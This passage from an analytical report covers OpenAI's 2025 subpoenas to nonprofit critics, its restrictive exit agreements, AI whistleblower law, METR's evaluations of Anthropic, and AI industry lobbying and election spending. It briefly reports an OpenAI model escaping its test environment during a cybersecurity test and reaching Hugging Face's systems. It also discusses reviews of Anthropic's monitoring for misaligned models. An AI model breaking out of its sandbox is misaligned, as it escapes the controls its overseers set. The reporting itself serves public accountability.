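The HPE merger concerned wireless networks for offices, and Cisco remained a larger competitor. The AI in Mist's software finds network faults and has little in common with the general-purpose models that leading AI developers build. The merger therefore provides almost no evidence about whether one company could come to dominate those models.

HPE bypassed the lawyers who knew the case best by hiring people who could reach the two or three senior officials whose approval it needed. A leading AI developer or chipmaker could do the same. The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's deal with Groq, for example, could lead to a lawsuit only if the department's leadership agreed.

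An AI company might also have a stronger security argument than HPE did, because intelligence agencies and the armed forces already use AI models, and many officials see AI as a contest with China.

However, one settlement under one administration cannot show how often such appeals succeed. Leaders who favoured strict enforcement could use the same authority to overrule staff who wanted to let a merger through. State attorneys general, who are outside the president's control, can sue under federal antitrust law even after the Justice Department has settled, though a state has fewer lawyers and less money for a long trial against one of the world's richest companies. Congress could help them by requiring companies to disclose their lobbying contacts while a merger is under review, and by letting states take over a case the department wants to drop.

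## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

A company in a lawsuit can demand documents from people who are not part of the case, including its critics. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a suit by Elon Musk and planning a restructuring that many nonprofits opposed. It sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, saying it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was backing the groups. Several recipients said OpenAI was trying to intimidate them.

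### What a subpoena can demand of an outsider

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. A subpoena extends discovery to outsiders by ordering them to produce documents, testify or both, and a court can punish anyone who ignores one without a good excuse. In federal cases, a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena without a judge or anyone else neutral reviewing it first.

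Someone outside a lawsuit who thinks a subpoena for documents goes too far can object in writing, normally within 14 days. The party that sent the subpoena then needs a court order to get anything more. The outsider can also ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. Judges consider whether the documents are relevant, whether the work of finding them is proportionate to the case, and whether the party could get them from its opponent instead. Judges can also make a party that imposes an undue burden pay for it.

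Advocacy groups have some extra protection. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to reveal its members' names, because exposure would frighten people away. Federal courts in California apply similar reasoning to a campaign's internal messages. If a group shows that disclosure would probably deter its supporters, the party requesting the information must show that it is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is narrow.

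Answering a broad subpoena in full can take a small group months. If 20,000 emails might be relevant and one person can check 50 an hour, the job takes 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, before a lawyer looks at anything. Objecting takes much less work, but the group still needs a lawyer to write the objection, negotiate, and go to court if the other side does.

### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's suspicions

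Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding commitments in favour of business interests. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims in April 2025, accusing Musk of harassing the company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the counterclaims to proceed that August (Malay Mail, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to look for evidence of who was helping Musk.

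OpenAI also had some grounds for suspecting that competitors were working together. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help finance the failed bid for OpenAI. Musk's side had few documents about the bid to hand over, and said this was because the bidders had mostly communicated by talking.

Meanwhile, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve OpenAI's restructuring, and several nonprofits were campaigning against it. One of them, Encode, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. An amicus brief gives a court an outsider's view of a legal question, and filing one did not make Encode a party to the case.

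### What OpenAI asked for

In early August 2025, OpenAI sent one subpoena to Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, and another to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reprints. Six concerned possible links to Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three went further and asked for:

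- the names of all Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

The California legislature was still debating SB 53, a bill to require large AI developers to publish and follow safety plans. Calvin said the last request covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

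The Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies, was 19 months old that October. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, received a subpoena at home in Oklahoma, and the group received an identical one. The subpoenas asked for the names of all the group's funders and all its documents about OpenAI's governance and potential investors, but did not mention SB 53.

The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes this as a demand for all communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees. Johnston described it more carefully, saying the requests amounted in practice to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

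Such a list would help any company find out who was talking about it. A current employee who had spoken to a watchdog in confidence might lose their job if the watchdog had to hand over the messages. Others would then hesitate to speak to the watchdog, even if OpenAI never used the list against anyone.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October 2025 article, reports that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving subpoenas. Besides Encode and The Midas Project, the known recipients were the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

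### OpenAI's explanation

Calvin described the subpoenas publicly on October 10, 2025, and Kwon answered the same day. Kwon said Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had been among the first outsiders to file in Musk's support, without fully disclosing its funding. He said it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He later said that other groups, some newly formed, had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

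According to Kwon, subpoenas are a routine way to gather facts and do not accuse the recipient of anything. A group with no relevant documents could say so. Asking for "all" documents was a standard opening request, which lawyers on both sides would then negotiate down. The deputy was working for the law firm's usual delivery company, which often employs deputies part-time, and had called Calvin to arrange a time.

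Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. He said the company had offered comments to align the bill with other standards, and pointed out that it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI and let US and British government institutes test its models.

Some of this is reasonable. A party with a harassment claim may look for people who helped the harasser, and lawyers do often begin with broad requests. Encode was also indirectly linked to Musk. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news, it had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises. That would justify asking about Musk's money, but it is weak grounds for demanding everything Encode had written about a state bill.

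Kwon's statement about SB 53 is technically defensible but leaves out a good deal. On August 11, the same month as the subpoenas, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter urged the state to treat a developer as complying with its rules if the developer had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European code. According to Calvin, this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). A company can request such a change without opposing a bill outright, but this one would have weakened SB 53 considerably.

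### What the recipients and OpenAI's own staff said

Calvin said Encode had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and that Musk had nothing to do with SB 53. He accepted that OpenAI might have acted in good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and Musk. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund The Midas Project. He added that the group had called Musk's management of xAI so bad that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", Futurism reports.

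Kwon had suggested that The Midas Project appeared suspiciously soon after Musk sued. Johnston says the group started around March 2024, which was about two weeks after Musk filed a state suit that he later dropped, and five months before he filed the federal one. The timing is consistent with Kwon's suspicion but is little evidence of who paid for the group.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed that the subpoenas were routine. Page said nonprofits often file amicus briefs and companies very rarely subpoena them for it. Encode's brief had already disclosed who funded it, and Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the same case. Page knew of three other recipients that had filed no brief: The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. All three had campaigned against the restructuring. Page was not neutral, having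 worked with several of the recipients on an open letter opposing the restructuring, but anyone can check these points against the public record.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way and called it a "scorched-earth" tactic. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the phrase was extremely exaggerated.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly, though he acknowledged this might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI and that the company had good reason to take part in debates on AI law. But he thought it could fight Musk with public information, and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, praised some of the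 company's safety work but criticised "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

### Costs, insurance and court rulings

The recipients lost time and paid lawyers' fees because of the subpoenas. Page called the result "an effective tax on criticism" of OpenAI, and said the effect would be the same whether the company meant to intimidate anyone or was only fishing for evidence. Calvin described the episode as the most stressful period of his working life.

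Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after the news coverage. He said only that "maybe" the subpoena was the cause, and insurers might hesitate to cover any small group whose work consists of accusing very large companies of misconduct. Without liability insurance, a watchdog has to pay its own legal bills if somebody sues over what it has written. Being refused insurance may have mattered more than the subpoena itself, but the evidence for it is one person's account.

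No court is known to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas. Encode objected and refused to hand anything over. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection, while Kwon says lawyers for the two sides had civil exchanges. Kwon announced in October that discovery was closed, with most of OpenAI's questions still unanswered.

Meta, which had far more money to resist than the nonprofits, received a subpoena in the same case. According to Quartz, OpenAI served it on June 18, 2025, and Meta objected on July 2. The companies discussed the request four times before OpenAI asked the court to enforce it. Meta argued that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk instead of burdening an outsider. In late August a magistrate judge, a junior judge who handles such disputes, ruled that discovery about Musk's bid and any role Meta played in it would have to wait, as Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI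 Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

That ruling did not cover the nonprofits, but one of OpenAI's nine requests to Encode concerned the same bid. A court might well have narrowed Encode's subpoena too. However, Encode would have had to pay to go to court for such a ruling, and it avoided court only because OpenAI did not pursue the matter.

### Did OpenAI mean to intimidate its critics?

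The best evidence of an improper motive is the request for everything Encode had on SB 53. The request was not limited to Musk, and it came while the legislature was still considering the bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed Calvin and Johnston personally, not just their organisations. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring.

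Much of this could have an innocent explanation. Lee thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely, although he wasn't sure that was any better. The timing may also be a coincidence, since the lawsuit's schedule determined when OpenAI could seek evidence. The company didn't enforce the subpoenas, perhaps because it never cared about the documents, or perhaps because its lawyers thought they weren't worth a court fight.

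Kwon's response counts somewhat against the theory that the lawyers acted unsupervised, because he defended the request when he could have apologised for it as overbroad. This shows that a senior executive was willing to stand by the subpoenas afterwards, but it is weaker evidence about why the company sent them. In the Boeing and HPE cases, investigators obtained internal records of what employees and lobbyists were trying to do. No similar records have emerged from OpenAI, so the charge of deliberate intimidation remains an inference.

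Owners of other AI companies have also used the courts against people who obstructed them. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in October 2025 a magistrate judge let Musk's side serve a subpoena by courier on a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, after 11 failed attempts to deliver it in person. But unlike Encode, that executive had directly witnessed the events in dispute.

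A closer parallel is the lawsuit that Musk's social network, X, filed in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024 under California's anti-SLAPP law, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. That law would probably not have protected Encode or The Midas Project from OpenAI's subpoenas, because OpenAI did not sue them.

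### What happened to the critics and the bill

If OpenAI meant to silence these groups, it largely failed. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. Until then, Calvin had avoided discussing the full subpoena because he wanted the debate to stay on the bill's merits. When he did speak, his account spread widely and drew far more attention to OpenAI's lobbying than a three-person group normally could.

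The attorneys general approved OpenAI's restructuring with conditions, and the company completed it in October, giving Microsoft a 27 percent stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Nothing indicates that the subpoenas influenced the approval. In January 2026 the judge sent Musk's case to trial.

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law, SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The law requires a company to follow its own published safety framework, and OpenAI's called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

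Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it had complied. The company argued that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy, only substitutes for one. Calvin said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful rule before the release. This is a fair point, because a safety plan does little to constrain a company that can reinterpret it after the fact.

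California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating the accusation. His office opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The office then served OpenAI with a subpoena about the security and risks of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. There is no known connection between that investigation and The Midas Project's complaint.

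The public record also overrepresents groups that kept talking. Encode and The Midas Project are known because they went public, while a group that quietly dropped a campaign, or never started one, would go unnoticed. Johnston said the subpoena might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced or more easily intimidated. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the things about OpenAI that have unsettled nonprofit leaders. Many of these leaders may also hope for grants from OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which would give them another reason to be careful about what they publish.

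Courts could reduce the risk without stopping companies from gathering evidence. They could require a party to get a judge's permission before subpoenaing an advocacy group about its lobbying or sources, and to pay the group's legal costs if the request proves too broad. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have asked Encode whether Musk funded it, but would have had to explain to a judge why it needed the group's messages about SB 53.

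## OpenAI's exit agreements and the freedom of safety researchers to speak

Watchdogs such as The Midas Project rely partly on information from people inside AI companies. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity worth millions of dollars.

Outsiders can usually test a model only once its developer releases it or gives them access. Employees use models months earlier, see test results that the company never publishes, and know which warnings their managers ignored. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic was keeping its most capable model for internal use. An AI researcher may notice a danger long before any regulator hears of it, as some of Boeing's engineers did with MCAS.

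### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, a form of equity that gave them a share of future profits. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, because people accept a lower salary in the hope that the company will succeed. Units vest once an employee has worked long enough to earn them, and most people would then regard them as their own property.

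OpenAI's paperwork made that ownership conditional. An employee who left had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose the vested units. That term normally means a promise not to sue over past disputes, so a new employee who read the condition had little reason to worry. But the release also contained a non-disparagement clause, which banned the former employee for life from criticising OpenAI, and a clause that made the agreement secret. Kelsey Piper's report in Vox, quoted in Willison (2024), made these terms public. Someone who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose the units. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, some people had only a week to decide.

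OpenAI also controlled who could take part in the occasional sales where former staff could exchange their units for cash, so even those who kept their units had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $300,000 a year and leaves after three years with $1.5 million in vested units. Refusing to sign would cost the equivalent of five years' salary. Signing would preserve the units, but the researcher could still lose them by speaking out later. If the units tripled in value as the company became more successful, one critical interview could cost $4.5 million. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because a researcher who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing $4.5 million would face an expected loss of $450,000.

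*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign its exit agreement when he left in 2024. Because he had not signed, he was free to describe the terms. Vox published them on May 17.

The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the post, in which he also said he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Other senior executives had signed such documents too, so several people at the top had a chance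 to notice the terms, though they may have signed without reading every clause.

OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their units, and released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. They still had the ordinary duty to keep company secrets. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that other OpenAI agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

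### Anthropic's agreements and the "right to warn" letter

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though less money depended on signing them. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on an online forum that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them that June, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had left people unsure whether they could say they had signed one.

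In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks
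- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

The letter contained few specific charges. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo made only one in the accompanying newspaper interview. He said some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggests the charges seemed thin because the signatories' agreements stopped them from saying more.

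Later reporting supports that explanation. The journalist Keach Hagey wrote in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that one of OpenAI's directors heard about it from an employee, not from Altman. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they needed an employee to tell them what had happened.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

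AI companies and their researchers had argued over publication before. In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She had co-written a paper, later published as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which argued that large language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from their training data and could mislead people with fluent text. Google was building such models into its products. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

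Gebru says Google fired her. She says she asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and told Google she would arrange a date to leave if it would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also cited an email in which she had criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said Gebru had resigned. He said the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, although Google's reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google had often approved papers on much shorter notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her.

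The two sides agree on most of the events and mainly dispute whether an offer to leave later counts as a resignation. Employers commonly review papers before publication, and Dean's scientific objections may have been sincere. But the conference accepted the paper after its own review, and Google could have published a reply, as scientists normally do, instead of insisting that its employees' names be removed. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been collecting evidence about Gebru's treatment.

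### Dismissals and restrictions since 2025

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to them and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but outsiders cannot judge the accusation. Other employees don't know whether it is true either, and some may decide that objecting is too risky even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

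AI companies can also restrict what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had started to delay some papers on generative AI for six months and had become reluctant to release research that made its models look bad beside competitors'. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year. Delaying a paper is easy to defend when competitors could copy the technical advance it describes, but holding back unflattering results deprives customers of information they need.

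Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to press reports, he told colleagues that its economic research team was struggling to do rigorous work while also serving as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, the executive who later defended the subpoenas to nonprofits, told staff that OpenAI was more than a research institution and had to take responsibility for outcomes as well as study them.

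These cases are few compared with the thousands of people who work at the leading AI companies, and each has a plausible explanation besides retaliation. They show that disputes over safety and publication continue, but they don't show how often companies punish researchers for them.

### What the law protects

No single American law protects whistleblowers in AI. The table compares the main rules that apply and the leading federal proposal.

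| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | employees of frontier developers who work on serious safety risks | breaches of the law, or dangers from a "catastrophic" risk | state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and internal investigators |
| New York's general whistleblower law | employees, former employees and individual contractors | illegal acts, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | supervisors and public bodies |
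| EU whistleblower directive | employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | breaches of the EU's AI Act and certain other EU laws | the company and public authorities, or the public in limited cases |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | people who work for AI companies | violations, security flaws, or substantial and specific dangers to the public or national security | Congress, the Justice Department and other authorities, managers |

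SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That rule would help someone in the position of OpenAI's former safety executive, but SB 53 probably would not have covered her objections, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

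Sayidali and colleagues give an example of a danger that the law might not cover. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who predicted this and warned the government. The break-in was serious, but the employee might have struggled to show in advance that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion.

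Most states protect only reports of illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, though Illinois similarly widened its general whistleblower law in 2025. Neither law helps much in California, where many AI researchers work.

The EU's rules cover more kinds of worker, and since August 2026 they have applied to reports about the AI Act. They let a worker go public if the authorities fail to act, or if the danger to the public is imminent. But they cover only reports of breaches of EU law, so they do not protect a worker who reports a danger that the Act does not address. An American employee of an American company might also find it hard to enforce rights under European law.

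Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the federal bill in May 2025, MeriTalk reports. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says 22 groups wrote to support it. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. That June, Grassley and another sponsor, Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would also cover contractors, which matters because AI companies often use outsiders to test models.

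If Congress does not pass the bill by January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic majorities are eager to investigate technology companies. Congressional subpoenas could help employees in the meantime, because a company generally cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from testifying to Congress.

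None of the three American measures in the table clearly protects an employee who goes to a journalist or a nonprofit. Protecting such disclosures has risks, since an employee can be mistaken or have a grudge, and publishing the details of a security flaw could help criminals. But a researcher who warns a government that depends on their company may get no response. A law could allow disclosure to the press as a last resort, as the EU's does, while still protecting technical secrets.

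### Outside evaluators work on the company's terms

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covered Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have censored the review or stopped its publication, but it asked only for minor changes.

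Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR saw those examples only because Anthropic allowed it to.

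Anthropic has since given METR better terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have roughly the same access as employees and that Anthropic could no longer veto what they published. Anthropic can still demand the removal of certain kinds of confidential information, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. Six METR employees have moved into Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

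The first results under these terms came out on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate concern, especially for people who want AI development to slow down. But the removals mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment, because nobody outside can check the evidence behind it.

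*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR does not deserve that trust. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The essay also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

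The objection about authority is stronger than the one about friendships. On the same day as its assessment, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. An evaluator compromised by friendships would have little reason to publish that. But Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, and those examiners have legal authority, so a bank cannot end their access because it dislikes their findings.

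### Government institutes in Britain and the United States

The British and American governments have both set up bodies to test AI, and Britain's has more resources. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with a much smaller staff, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

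Public money makes both institutes less dependent on AI companies than a nonprofit might be, but neither is independent of its government. The department that runs the British institute also wants AI companies to invest in the UK, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The American institute's first director left soon after the administration changed that year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name and made it the industry's main point of contact in government.

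Both institutes have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a company could refuse the next test without breaking the law. But the American institute's staff have a protection that company researchers lack. Federal whistleblower law covers government employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law.

### Employees who have spoken out

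Many AI company employees criticise the industry openly and keep their jobs. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research if that became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

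Signing the letter took little courage for many of the employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a statement of support from OpenAI as a company. The letter is good evidence that employees can discuss the dangers of AI, but weak evidence that they can oppose their employers.

An earlier letter is better evidence of that. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on how it could use AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were then said to be negotiating the kind of arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A company can dismiss one critic quietly, but if it dismissed hundreds of engineers, it could lose them to competitors eager to hire them.

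Former employees have also become freer to speak. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 and explained in *The New York Times* that she objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Under the old exit terms, she could have lost all her vested equity for publishing that article.

However, Hitzig and the people who signed the two letters mostly gave opinions about decisions that were already public. A researcher who wants to reveal that an unreleased model failed a safety test has to disclose a company secret, and cannot rely on a thousand colleagues to do the same.

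## AI companies' lobbying and election spending in the United States

Congress and the state legislatures will decide whether AI researchers get stronger whistleblower protection and whether their employers face binding safety rules. AI companies, executives and investors spent heavily to influence those legislatures before the November 2026 midterm elections. Some backed candidates who favour light national rules, while others, including Anthropic's chief executive, funded a campaign for stricter ones.

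### How the money reaches legislators

American companies may not give their own money to candidates for Congress, and in 2026 an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. Anyone who wants to spend more has to do so in some other way.

A company that pays lobbyists to talk to officials must report each quarter how much it spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not what it asked for. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

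These figures leave out state-level lobbying and lobbying by other large AI developers, such as Google and Meta. Even so, lobbying is cheap for these companies. OpenAI alone had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, more than a thousand times what all three spent on lobbying.

Donors can also finance super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC can buy millions of dollars of advertising against a legislator, but it must name its donors.

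A donor who wants to stay anonymous can give to a dark money group, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Suppose an investor gives $10 million to such a group, which passes the money to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the group as its donor, and voters may never learn the investor's name.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. The Center campaigns for limits on political money and regards the spending as a danger to democracy. AI super PACs spent $79 million, less than half the amount donated, on 68 House and Senate races, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Some of the rest was still unspent after the election.

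The $79 million that AI super PACs spent was also only about 2 percent of all spending by outside groups on congressional races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts at $3.69 billion. The super PACs could still matter in a single primary, where a few million dollars is a lot of money.

### The cryptocurrency industry's model

The AI donors copied a method cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. A cryptocurrency super PAC, Fairshake, raised a very large sum, attacked a few candidates who wanted strict rules, and ran ads supporting friendly candidates in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, lost his seat that year, Fairshake took credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

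This kind of spending can work without changing many election results. A legislator who has seen one colleague lose after a $40 million campaign may avoid the subject without the super PAC spending anything on that legislator. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. How much Fairshake contributed is uncertain, because President Trump also supported the law.

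Fairshake also made itself look more powerful than it was. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC spends relatively small sums on many races its preferred candidates are almost certain to win. A Fairshake spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 percent. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

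### Two camps within the AI industry

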